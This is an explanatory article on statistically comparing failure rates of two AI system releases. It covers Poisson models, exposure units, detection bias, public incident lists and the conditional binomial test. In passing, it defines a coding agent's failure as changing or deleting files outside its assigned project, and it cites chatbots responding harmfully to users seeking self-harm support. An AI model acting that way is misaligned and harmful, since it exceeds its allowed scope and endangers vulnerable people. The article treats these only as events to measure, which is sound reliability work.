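# Comparing the failure rates of two deployed AI systems from event counts

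## Failure counts, exposure and the Poisson model

Comparing the failure rates of two systems means using the number of failures each had over a period of use to decide whether one is really more prone to fail. Engineers face this problem when they replace one version of a software service with another, and medical researchers face it when they compare rates of illness in two groups of patients. The periods of use often differ in length, and the failures are often so few that their counts vary a good deal by chance. Analysts usually treat each count as a draw from a Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events that occur at random at a steady average rate, and calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

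In an invented example, a company runs a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software with little supervision. Release A failed 6 times in 20,000 agent-hours, where one agent-hour is one copy of the agent working for one hour. Its replacement, release B, failed 9 times in 10,000 agent-hours. The company wants to know whether B is a worse release or whether the difference is due to chance.

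### From counts to rates

Each occurrence of a defined kind of malfunction counts as one failure. Exposure is the amount of use during which a failure could occur and be observed. We measure it here in agent-hours, though tasks or miles would suit other systems.

Failure counts are hard to interpret without knowing the exposure. Pandey, Dang and colleagues (2019), in *Annual Interruption Rate as a KPI, its measurement and comparison*, describe this problem at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which rents out virtual machines. Interruptions increased as the fleet grew, so a higher count could mean a worse platform or just a larger one. Azure's engineers divided the count by machine-years and reported the number of interruptions a customer should expect from running 100 machines for a year.

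The failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. The company can't observe λ directly, but it estimates 3 failures per 10,000 hours for A and 9 for B. The rate ratio R is the new system's failure rate divided by the old one's, and the observed ratio is 9/3 = 3. If the company ran both releases again under identical conditions, it would get somewhat different counts and a different observed ratio, but R would be the same.

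### The Poisson process

We need a model of how failures arise to estimate how much the counts would vary. In a Poisson process, events occur one at a time, independently and at a constant rate. For release A, this would mean that two failures never happen at the same instant, that a failure on Monday does not change the chance of one on Tuesday, and that the hourly risk of failure is the same in the first week as in the last. Real deployments break these assumptions to some degree, for instance when one outage causes several failures together.

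Where the assumptions hold, the number N of failures in exposure t has the probabilities

P(N = k) = e^(−λt) (λt)^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! = 1). The distribution depends only on the product of the rate and the exposure, so 20,000 hours at 3 failures per 10,000 hours gives the same distribution as 10,000 hours at 6 per 10,000.

That product, λt, is the mean count. To see why, multiply each k by its probability and add up the results. One factor of k cancels against k!, which leaves λt times the sum of all the Poisson probabilities, and those sum to 1. The same cancellation shows that the average of k(k − 1) is (λt)². The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, equals the average of k(k − 1) plus the mean minus the square of the mean:

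(λt)² + λt − (λt)² = λt

Under the Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its mean, so the company can estimate from a single count how much the result would vary if it repeated the trial. This is also the assumption that leaves the model most vulnerable. If the variance of real counts exceeds their mean, every calculation below understates the role of chance.

The natural estimate of λ is the count n divided by the exposure t. *Breaking Hypothesis Testing for Failure Rates* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of λ that makes the observed count most probable. The logarithm of the probability of n failures is −λt + n ln(λt) − ln(n!). Its slope with respect to λ is −t + n/λ, which is zero at λ = n/t. With several observation periods, the estimate is total failures divided by total exposure, so it is the same whether the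 company logs failures daily or monthly.

The estimate is right on average, since its mean is λt/t = λ. Its variance is λt/t² = λ/t, so four times the exposure halves the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Putting the estimated rates into this formula gives 3 ± 1.2 failures per 10,000 hours for A and 9 ± 3 for B, where the second figure is one standard deviation. As a fraction of the estimate, the standard deviation is 1/√n, about 41% for A and 33% for B. B's estimate is proportionally more precise, despite half the exposure, because it is based on more failures. A system with 6 failures in 20 million hours would have a far lower estimated rate than A, but its standard deviation would still be 41% of the estimate.

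### Why rare failures give Poisson counts

The Poisson formula also applies when a system has a great many opportunities to fail and a tiny chance of failing at each, even if the system contains nothing like a random clock.

Suppose that a service handles a million requests and that each fails independently with probability 0.00001, so the mean number of failures is 10. The exact distribution is the binomial, which describes the number of failures in a fixed number of independent trials with the same failure probability. It gives a probability of no failures of 0.99999^1,000,000, or 0.00004540. The Poisson formula with mean 10 gives e^(−10), which is the same to that many digits. The agreement extends to other counts. With n trials of probability p, the binomial probability of k failures is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, times p^k, times (1 − p)^(n−k). When n is large and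 np stays fixed, the product of the first two factors approaches (np)^k/k! and the last factor approaches e^(−np). Multiplying these limits gives the Poisson formula.

Le Cam bounded the error of the Poisson approximation in 1960, and *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) gives a short proof. Each request, which fails with a tiny probability p, can be paired with a Poisson count of mean p so that the two differ with probability at most p². The total number of failures and the total Poisson count then differ with probability at most the sum of p² over all requests, which is 0.0001 for the million requests. The Poisson probability of any statement about the count, such as "15 failures or more", is therefore within 0.0001 of the true probability. A sharper result by Barbour and Hall, restated in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020), lowers the bound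 to the largest failure probability of any single request, here 0.00001.

Neither bound requires every request to have the same chance of failure. If half the requests were easy, with a failure probability of 0.000005, and half were hard, with 0.000015, the mean would still be 10 and Le Cam's bound would rise only to 0.000125. This matters for AI systems, whose requests differ widely in difficulty. The independence assumption is harder to relax, and neither bound covers requests that fail together because they trigger the same bug.

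### Do AI agents fail at a constant rate?

Researchers have studied this mostly within single tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used the evaluation organisation METR's results on 170 tasks to propose that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task. Under that model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, gave a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

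Ord has since changed position, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that the hazard rate, the risk that an agent which has not yet failed will fail at the next moment, probably falls as a task proceeds. But Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the kind of success curve researchers usually fit cannot establish this decline, provided the curve is not too steep. Tasks that differ in difficulty but each have a constant hazard rate produce the same curve, because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

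The dispute probably matters less than it seems when comparing two releases. If each release handles thousands of separate tasks and rarely fails on any one of them, the total count is close to Poisson whether the risk within a task rises, falls or stays level. Task length could matter more. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. If coding agents behave the same way, a release that happens to get longer jobs could show a higher failure rate per hour for that reason alone.

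### How far a count scatters

Suppose that release A's true mean over 20,000 hours is exactly 6. The Poisson formula gives these chances for the count that the company would actually see:

| Failures | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 8.9% |
| 4 | 13.4% |
| 5 | 16.1% |
| 6 | 16.1% |
| 7 | 13.8% |
| 8 | 10.3% |
| 9 | 6.9% |
| 10 or more | 8.4% |

With no change in the software, the company would see exactly 6 failures about one time in six. It would see 9 or more failures 15% of the time and 3 or fewer another 15% of the time. Two identical releases, each with a mean of 6, would differ by three or more failures in nearly half of all comparisons. If A and B had run for the same number of hours, 6 failures against 9 would have been unremarkable. B's 9 failures are more striking because B would be expected to fail only 3 times at A's observed rate.

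### Hypothesis tests

A hypothesis test is a rule for making this kind of judgement. It starts from a null hypothesis, usually of no difference, which here means that the two failure rates are equal (R = 1). The alternative hypothesis is what the tester concludes if the test rejects the null. In a one-sided test, the alternative is that B fails more often than A, so a low count for B cannot trigger an alarm. In a two-sided test, the alternative is that the rates differ in either direction. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) reject the common advice to always use two-sided tests. They argue that a one-sided test is appropriate when the practical question is whether a new drug is at least as good as the old one. A company deciding whether to withdraw a release is in much the same position. It should choose the direction before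 it looks at the counts, because choosing afterwards gives it two chances at a false alarm.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and the rest of the model were correct. If the company knew that A's rate was exactly 3 per 10,000 hours, B's count would have a mean of 3 under the null hypothesis, and the one-sided p-value would be the Poisson probability of 9 or more failures, which is 0.4%. This calculation makes the evidence look stronger than it is because it ignores the uncertainty about A's rate. If the shared rate were 5 per 10,000 hours, A's count would have a mean of 10 and would still be 6 or fewer 13% of the time, while B's chance of 9 or more failures would rise to 6.8%. A fair test has to let both counts vary, and the conditional binomial test does this by fixing only their total.

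To reach a decision, a tester sets a threshold and declares a difference when the p-value is at or below it. This threshold, the false-positive level α, is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. The tester chooses how large a chance to accept, often 5% by convention. Pandey and colleagues explain why a threshold is needed by imagining a team that raises an alarm whenever the new version's estimated rate is higher than the old version's. If the two systems were equal, the alarm would go off about half the time. The team could require a difference so large that the alarm never went off, but then it would miss every real deterioration.

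Suppose a system is known from long experience to average 6 failures per 20,000 hours, and the company will raise an alarm if a new release reaches 11 in the same exposure. If the new release fails at the old rate, it has a 4.3% chance of triggering a false positive. If it fails at twice the old rate, its mean is 12, and it has a 65% chance of reaching 11 failures. This 65% is the test's power, its chance of detecting a difference of a stated size, and the remaining 35% is the false-negative rate, β. Raising the alarm threshold to 13 failures would reduce the false-positive rate to 0.9%, but would also reduce power to 42%.

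These figures hold only if the failures follow the Poisson model. Pandey and colleagues therefore distinguish the significance level the tester chooses from the actual false-positive rate, which is how often the test gives a significant result on real data from systems with equal failure rates.

### What a p-value is not

A p-value of 3% does not mean that there is a 3% chance that the two releases have equal failure rates. The American Statistical Association's guidance, *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), describes a p-value as "a statement about data in relation to a specified hypothetical explanation". The calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot give the probability of that hypothesis. The two probabilities can differ widely. If 10 of every 100 new releases had double the old failure rate and the other 90 were no worse, the alarm at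 11 failures would go off for about 6.5 of the bad releases and 3.8 of the good ones. More than a third of the alarms would be false, although the false-positive rate is 4.3%.

Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misreadings in every group, including statisticians and teachers of research methods. They attribute part of the problem to the way common practice mixes two historical approaches. Ronald Fisher used the p-value to measure the evidence in one particular case, whereas Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule with a fixed α that would limit errors over many uses.

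A p-value also doesn't measure the size of a difference. With enough exposure, a rate ratio of 1.01 will produce a tiny p-value. Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value can also come from a broken assumption. For example, if all nine of B's failures came from a single bad afternoon, the p-value could be small even if the underlying rates were equal. A large p-value does not show that two systems are equally reliable. In the alarm example, a release with twice the old failure rate has fewer than 11 failures about one time in three.

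## Deciding what to count and over what exposure

A test of two failure rates needs a count and an exposure for each system, and the calculation is the same however those four numbers were obtained. Before comparing releases A and B, the company has to decide what counts as a failure, how serious it must be, which dates to include and how to measure use. It also needs some idea of how many failures its monitors miss. The unit of exposure or the quality of the monitoring can by itself produce an observed ratio of 3 when the true ratio is 1.

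### Defining a failure

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) found no consensus, as of July 2025, on what an AI "incident" is. The paper's working definition includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose the company watches its new release, B, more closely and logs near misses for it, but had logged only actual damage for A. B would look worse even if the two releases were identical.

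The company should therefore write down one definition for both releases before anyone looks at the counts. For a coding agent, a failure might be any task in which the agent changed or deleted files outside its assigned project. Some cases will still be borderline, and the people who judge them should not know which release each case came from. Reclassifying even a few failures matters when counts are this low. If a reviewer decided afterwards that three of B's nine failures were the user's fault, the observed ratio would fall from 3 to 2.

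*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) suggests a template with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. Its main example is the number of conversations per year in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, among conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The template is useful mainly because the analyst has to define the exposure in the same sentence as the failure.

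A definition should also specify that the count is of failures, not reports of them. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's news-based monitor and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### Severity and dates

A high severity threshold can leave too few failures for a stable estimate. Suppose that only one of A's failures and three of B's destroyed a customer's data. The rate ratio for those failures would be 6, but one more such failure of A would have cut it to 3. A lower threshold gives larger counts and steadier estimates, but includes failures that may not matter to the decision.

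Counting failures separately at each severity level avoids a problem with weighted totals, which do not follow a Poisson distribution. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) proposes a failure budget that gives a weight of 3 to a critical failure, 2 to high severity, 1 to medium and 0.5 to low, then divides the total by thousands of requests. This may work as a management target. But if the number of critical failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, their weighted total has mean 3m and variance 9m, so a Poisson test would understate the role of chance.

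Bajaj's worked example also shows how easy it is to get exposure wrong. One critical and one high-severity failure in 100,000 requests give a weighted total of 5, or 0.05 per 1,000 requests. That is 5% of the budget of 1 per 1,000, but the example lists it as 50% and gives the system a warning.

The severity scale has to measure the harm in question. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports. None of the 75 had the top severity rating, although people had died in some well-known crashes of the period. The ratings came from a field about national-security impact, which is a poor measure of injuries.

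The dates need as much care as the definition. If a run of bad days prompted the comparison, counting those days will exaggerate B's rate, because the company would not have made the comparison if those days had been normal. The window should start on a date chosen for some other reason, such as the release date, and it's safest to compare the two systems over their first weeks after release.

The end of the window matters because failures may be noticed or reported late. In the self-driving records, Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days between an incident and its report. Suppose the company's customers take ten days to notice a failure, and the company counts B's failures on the last day of a 30-day window. The count will miss about a third of B's failures, those from the last ten days, while A's older failures will all have been noticed. The company can fix this by waiting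 the same length of time after each release's window ends before counting its failures.

### Azure's interruption rate

Microsoft's engineers adopted Azure's interruption rate for reasons that apply to many other systems. They had long tracked the total time that customers' virtual machines were down, but Pandey and colleagues describe two problems with this measure. Total downtime grows with the fleet, as a raw count of interruptions does. Short interruptions also add little to it, even though they can ruin a session for customers running games. A hundred 30-second reboots add up to less downtime than a single one-hour outage. A later paper by Pandey and colleagues adds a practical reason: Azure's monitoring could record that an interruption had happened much more accurately than how long it lasted.

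The replacement, the Annual Interruption Rate, counts only running time towards its 100 machine-years. To see why, suppose a machine runs for an average of nine days between failures and takes one day to repair. It fails once every 10 calendar days. If repairs slowed to 11 days, it would fail once every 20 calendar days, and its failure rate would seem to have halved only because repairs took longer. In both cases, the machine fails once per nine days of running time.

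The running time is also easy to add up. Pandey and colleagues show that, under a constant failure rate, the total can simply include the time run by machines that are still running when the observation ends.

Using running time instead of calendar time makes little practical difference at Azure, because machines are rarely down. It could matter a great deal for a coding agent that spends hours waiting for a person to approve its next step. If release A spent half of its 20,000 hours waiting and B never waited, A's rate per active hour would be 6 per 10,000 and the ratio would be 1.5.

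An interruption rate gives a two-second pause the same weight as a day-long outage, so a company that cares about both frequency and duration needs two measures.

### Hours or tasks

Suppose now that both releases were active throughout, but that A completes two tasks an hour and B completes six.

| | Release A | Release B | Ratio (B/A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Agent-hours | 20,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 |
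| Tasks | 40,000 | 60,000 | 1.5 |
| Failures per 10,000 hours | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Failures per 10,000 tasks | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

B fails three times as often as A per hour, but equally often per task. The per-task ratio equals the per-hour ratio multiplied by A's speed and divided by B's, which here gives 3 × 2/6 = 1. More data would not remove the difference between the two ratios, because both are correct but measure different things.

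The better unit depends on what will stay fixed after the decision. If the company has 60,000 tasks to complete, it should expect nine failures with either release, although B will finish in 10,000 hours instead of 30,000. The per-task rate is therefore the one to use when choosing which release should do the work. If the company instead keeps the same number of agents running around the clock, B will produce three times as many failures each week, along with three times as much finished work. The engineers who clean up after those failures need to plan for the per-hour rate.

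The best unit of exposure also depends on what causes the failures. A bug that corrupts a file once in every ten thousand saves will cause failures in proportion to the work done, while a login that expires after a day of continuous running will cause them in proportion to time. If the causes are mixed, neither unit will give a perfectly constant rate, and the company may do best to report both and name in advance the one it will base the decision on.

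Google generally measures availability as the share of requests that succeed, rather than the share of time a service is up. *Embracing Risk* explains that Google's services run in so many places that some part of them is nearly always working, which makes "uptime" hard to interpret. But a request-based measure gives the most weight to the heaviest users. If one customer submits 90% of the tasks, the overall failure rate mostly reflects that customer's tasks, and a release that failed on every task for everyone else would raise it by at most 10 percentage points. To avoid biases in the usual metrics, Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Meaningful Availability*, developed a measure for Google's office software based on the uptime that users experience.

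"Task" also has to mean the same thing for both systems. If B splits each customer request into three tasks and A does not, B only appears three times as fast in the log, and the ratio per customer request is still 3. Even with consistent logging, one system may receive harder tasks than the other, which requires a different kind of correction.

### When monitors miss failures

So far the counts have included every failure, which real monitoring rarely achieves. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the company notices a given failure, and suppose that it notices each one independently of the rest. If the true count has mean μ = λt, the probability of k detected failures and m missed ones is

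e^(−μ) × (dμ)^k / k! × ((1 − d)μ)^m / m!

The company doesn't know m, so we add up this expression over every possible value of m. The last factor sums to e^((1−d)μ), which leaves

P(k detected) = e^(−dμ) (dμ)^k / k!

This is the Poisson formula with mean dλt. The detected failures behave exactly like the failures of a system whose true rate is dλ, and any test based on them compares d times λ for the two releases:

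expected ratio of detected rates = R × (detection probability for B) / (detection probability for A)

If the company catches 30% of A's failures and 90% of B's, B's detected failure rate will be three times A's even if the two releases are equally reliable. This could explain the entire difference in the example. A's six detected failures would correspond to about 20 actual failures in 20,000 hours, and B's nine to about 10 in 10,000 hours, so both releases would fail about 10 times per 10,000 hours.

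More exposure makes this error look more convincing, because the observed ratio gets closer to 3 and the p-value shrinks, although R is 1. Checking whether the counts look Poisson won't reveal the error, because they are Poisson. If monitors catch the same share of both releases' failures, even one as low as 30%, the expected ratio is unchanged, though the smaller counts make the comparison less precise.

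Crash reporting by car manufacturers is an example of unequal detection. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) covers 392 such crashes from 12 companies. Some manufacturers receive crash data automatically from their cars, while others may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. NHTSA warns that a company with better data transmission may report more crashes for that reason alone. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which covers data up to August 2025, repeats the warning.

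Detection can also depend on the kind of failure. Bajaj collected 36 AI incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, press reports and other public sources, and classed 19 (53%) as silent, meaning that no alert fired and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, but 8 of the 13 safety and compliance failures were. If release A tends to write subtly wrong code and release B tends to crash, a count based on automatic alerts will miss a larger share of A's failures and make A look better than it should.

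The 53% figure is weak evidence about how often AI failures escape notice. Bajaj chose the incidents and labelled them alone. A second person classified 20 of them by type of failure and agreed every time, but did not check the "silent" label. Five of the 36 incidents were failures of the evaluation system, which are silent by definition in Bajaj's scheme. Excluding them lowers the silent share from 19 of 36 to 14 of 31, or 45%. More fundamentally, the sample could not include failures that nobody ever discovered, so the figure can't be used to estimate 1 − d.

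### Correcting for unequal detection

The simplest remedy is to run one detector over the stored logs of both releases and discard failures found only through a channel that one release lacked. If customers could report failures of B through a new button, a failure reported that way should count only if the detector also finds it. This removes the most obvious source of bias, but the detection probability can still differ between the releases. The detector may catch a larger share of B's failures because B's logs are fuller, or a larger share of A's because engineers built it from A's past mistakes.

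The company can look for missed failures by auditing a random sample of tasks that the detector did not flag. When failures are rare, the audit must cover many tasks to have a good chance of finding any. If the detector missed 14 of A's 20 failures, they would be spread over almost 40,000 unflagged tasks. A thorough review of 1,000 of those tasks would find 0.35 failures on average, and none about 70% of the time.

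Even if the audit finds no missed failures, there could therefore still be many. If the detector missed failures in a fraction r of the unflagged tasks, the chance of finding none in a sample of 1,000 would be about e^(−1000r), which falls to 5% when r is 0.003. The company could not rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 120 missed failures in 40,000 tasks. It would do better to sample more heavily where failures are more likely, such as among tasks that a customer reopened, and then weight each finding by the inverse of its chance of selection.

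Engineers can also plant known failures in the logs and see how many the detector catches. If the detection probability is 30%, an estimate from 100 planted failures would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that planted failures resemble natural ones, and people tend to invent failures they already know how to find.

If the company uses such estimates to scale up the counts, it should not put the scaled counts into a Poisson test. Dividing A's count of 6 by 0.3 gives 20, and an actual Poisson count of 20 has a standard deviation of about 4.5. The scaled count has a standard deviation of about 8, even if the 30% is exactly right, because it is still based on six observations.

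Bounding d is often more practical than estimating it precisely. Suppose the company is confident it detects between 60% and 90% of A's failures and between 80% and 100% of B's. If the observed ratio is 3, the true ratio is between 3 × 0.6/1 = 1.8 and 3 × 0.9/0.8 = 3.4, before allowing for chance. If the two releases had equal failure rates, unequal detection could raise the expected ratio to at most 1/0.6 = 1.67. The company can therefore test the data against a ratio of 1.67 instead of 1. If the observed ratio is too high to be compatible with 1.67, the company can conclude that B has the higher failure rate without knowing either detection probability exactly. Unequal detection alone could produce an expected ratio of 3 only if the company caught no more than a third of A's failures, because d for B can't exceed 1.

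### Public incident lists

Outsiders usually have no logs to audit and must rely on public lists of incidents. These lists have both of the problems above, since they depend on what journalists and volunteers notice and seldom record how much people used the system.

Abraham and colleagues tested how much such a list reveals about self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision, so its records give a fairly complete count for comparison. The researchers sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", by applying the same rules to the level and trend of each series. The phases based on the AI Incident Database matched those based on California's reports in 15.3% of 85 months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097)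 = 0.062, which is close to chance.

Part of this result follows from the design. The database had no incident in 46 of the months, and the rules put all of these in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". California's records had collisions in every month, so those 46 months could not have matched. In the remaining 39, the phases agreed 13 times, when chance would have produced about 8 matches. The two sources also count different things, since the database covers other places and includes events that were not crashes, such as allegations of misleading advertising. (The paper dates the overlap from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months and not 85, so the exact period is uncertain.)

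Still, the monthly counts lead to much the same conclusion as the phases. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, and shifting one by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a statistically significant correlation. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations. Its collisions in California's records fell almost to zero, while incidents in the database rose slightly as press coverage increased.

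An exposure figure helps only if it covers the same activity as the count. Abraham and colleagues divided 39 incidents by 23.4 million autonomous miles to get 1.67 incidents per million miles, but all the miles were driven in California and some of the incidents happened elsewhere. They also suggest that growing use rather than growing danger explains the incident counts, because incidents per mile fell over time. That decline could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.27), so the data don't establish that the rate fell.

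The chatbot example from Mengesha and colleagues shows that counts and rates can move in opposite directions. They estimated that the number of conversations in which a chatbot responded harmfully to someone seeking support about suicide or self-harm rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. The total number of conversations seeking such support rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. Over the same period, matching incidents in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12. Someone who saw only the database would have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous.

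These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for its own users and models to every chatbot and assume that the share of users having such conversations was the same in both years. Using their own guesses about the size of the errors, the researchers estimated a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that harm per conversation had risen without a fall in use. They left the rest unclassified. Exposure is worth considering even if the exact figures are wrong, because a tripling of use could hide a large fall in the harmful share.

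Exposure is hard to obtain even where reporting is compulsory. NHTSA's order does not require companies to say how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety was still asking the agency to require standardised mileage reports.

A public incident list without exposure can show that a kind of failure happens and help investigators understand how. If its entries are genuine and free of duplicates, it also gives a minimum count. Twelve confirmed failures in at most a million hours of use mean a rate of at least 12 per million hours, however many others went unreported. Comparing two systems also requires the ratio of their exposures and the ratio of their detection probabilities, because the expected ratio of their entries is R multiplied by both. A chatbot with 40 entries could be as reliable as one with 10 if people used it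 twice as much and journalists were twice as likely to report each of its failures.

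## Testing two rates with the conditional binomial test

Suppose the company has fixed its definitions and its monitors catch the same share of both releases' failures. It can now compare A's 6 failures in 20,000 agent-hours with B's 9 in 10,000. If the releases are equally reliable, B's chance of failing 9 or more times depends heavily on their shared failure rate, which the company doesn't know.

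The conditional binomial test avoids this problem by treating the total of 15 failures as fixed and using only how they divide between the releases. B ran for a third of the 30,000 agent-hours. If an hour of B is as risky as an hour of A, each failure had a one-in-three chance of happening on B, whatever that risk is. The number of failures on B then follows a binomial distribution with 15 trials and a probability of one third. B should have about 5 failures, and the p-value is the chance that it would have 9 or more.

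### Weed seeds in clover

Józef Przyborowski and Henryk Wilenski proposed the test in 1940. *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means* (Krishnamoorthy and Thomson, 2004) describes it as by far the most common way to compare two Poisson means and retells its original example. A 100-gram sample taken from a sack of clover seed before it leaves the seller contains no seeds of dodder, a weed. When the sack arrives, the buyer takes another 100 grams and finds three dodder seeds. The buyer wants to know whether chance could explain the difference.

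The samples are the same size, so if the sack has not changed, each dodder seed was equally likely to turn up in either sample. The chance that all three would land in the buyer's sample is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5%. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson give 25% because they use a two-sided test, which also counts the opposite result. On either figure, the buyer has little evidence against the seller. The test works here even though one count is zero, which makes the observed ratio of the two rates impossible to calculate.

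Neither inventor seems to have survived the Second World War. Neyman (1952) dedicated a book to colleagues lost in the war, including Przyborowski, who took his own life when he could not escape the advancing German armies, and Wilenski, whom the dedication lists as missing.

Gamma-ray astronomers point a telescope at a possible source, then at empty sky nearby, and compare the two photon counts. This is the same problem as comparing two failure rates, with observing time as the exposure. The conditional binomial test is the standard solution, but *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance* (Cousins, Linnemann and Tucker, 2008) found that astronomers and particle physicists had almost entirely overlooked it.

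### Deriving the test

Let A's failure rate and exposure be λ0 and t0, and B's be λ1 and t1. Their mean counts are μ0 = λ0t0 and μ1 = λ1t1. If the two counts are independent, the probability of n0 failures for A and n1 for B is the product of two Poisson probabilities:

P(n0, n1) = [e^(−μ0) μ0^n0 / n0!] × [e^(−μ1) μ1^n1 / n1!]

We also need the probability of the total, n = n0 + n1. A total of 15 can arise in 16 ways, since B can have any number of failures from 0 to 15 and A has the rest. Adding up the probabilities of all the ways to reach a total of n gives

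P(total = n) = e^(−(μ0+μ1)) × Σ μ1^j μ0^(n−j) / (j! (n−j)!)

where j, the number of B's failures, runs from 0 to n. Write C(n, j) for n!/(j!(n−j)!), which is the number of ways to choose j failures out of n. The sum is then 1/n! times the sum of C(n, j) μ1^j μ0^(n−j), and the binomial theorem says that this last sum equals (μ0 + μ1)^n. So

P(total = n) = e^(−(μ0+μ1)) (μ0+μ1)^n / n!

This is the Poisson formula with mean μ0 + μ1, so the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count.

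The probability that B has j failures, given a total of n, is the joint probability divided by the probability of the total. The exponentials cancel, leaving

P(j for B, given n) = C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), where p = λ1t1 / (λ0t0 + λ1t1)

B's count therefore has a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p. If the two failure rates are equal, they cancel out of p as well:

p = t1 / (t0 + t1)

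This is B's share of the exposure, as the die-rolling argument suggested. The unknown common rate cancels, and the company knows everything else in the formula.

A numerical example shows that the common rate cancels. At a common rate of 5 failures per 10,000 hours, the chance of exactly 6 failures for A and 9 for B is 0.23%, and the chance of 15 failures in total is 10.2%. At a common rate of 3 per 10,000 hours, the two chances are 0.043% and 1.94%. Dividing the chance of the 6 and 9 split by the chance of 15 in total gives 2.2% at both rates.

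Statisticians call the common rate a nuisance parameter because it affects the data but is not what they want to know. Much of the test's appeal for Pandey and colleagues is that it removes this parameter, so the same procedure works at Azure whether the base failure rate is high or low.

### The result for releases A and B

The one-sided p-value is the probability that B would have n1 or more of the n failures:

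p-value = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), for j from n1 to n

With n = 15 and p = 1/3, each term is C(15, j) × 2^(15−j) divided by 3^15, which is 14,348,907.

| Failures of B, out of 15 | C(15, j) × 2^(15−j) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 320,320 | 2.23% |
| 10 | 96,096 | 0.67% |
| 11 | 21,840 | 0.15% |
| 12 to 15 | 4,091 | 0.03% |
| 9 or more | 442,347 | 3.08% |

The p-value is 442,347/14,348,907, or 0.031. If the company chose a false-positive level of 5% in advance, it should conclude that B has the higher failure rate.

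Equation 2.13 in Pandey and colleagues' paper, the final formula for the p-value, has a misprint. The binomial coefficient contains n1 where it needs j, so every term in the sum gets the coefficient of the first. Programmed as printed, the formula would give 5,005 × 127/14,348,907 for A and B, or 4.4% instead of 3.1%. The general binomial formula earlier in the paper is correct. Fay's function rateratio.test, for the statistical language R, does the whole calculation, and *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* (Fay, 2022) explains the method.

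The p-value of 3.1% is about eight times the 0.4% that came from treating A's rate as exactly 3 per 10,000 hours, because it accounts for the uncertainty in A's rate. A second calculation shows this directly. It gives every possible value of A's rate equal weight, then uses Bayes' rule to update the weights on A's six failures in 20,000 hours. For each rate, it finds the Poisson chance that an equally reliable B would fail nine or more times, then averages these chances using the updated weights. The result is also 3.1%, and the two methods agree exactly for any counts and exposures. Cousins and Wasserman (2024), in *PHYSTAT Informal Review*, recount that the physicist Jim Linnemann noticed the match numerically before proving it.

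With so few failures, small changes to the data can change the p-value substantially. If a reviewer removed one of B's nine failures, B would have 8 of the 14 remaining failures and the p-value would rise to 5.8%. Removing three would raise it to 18%.

The choice of exposure can matter even more. When the company measured use in tasks, A had completed 40,000 and B 60,000, so B's share of the exposure was 60%. If the two releases fail equally often per task, the expected number of failures for B is exactly 9 of the 15. The p-value is 61%. The same 15 failures are fairly good evidence that B fails more often per hour, but no evidence that it fails more often per task.

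### Does the total contain any information about the ratio?

The company chose how many hours to run each release, so the total number of failures would probably not be 15 if it repeated the trial. The test calculates the p-value as though the total had to be 15. This may seem artificial, and the test might discard useful evidence as a result.

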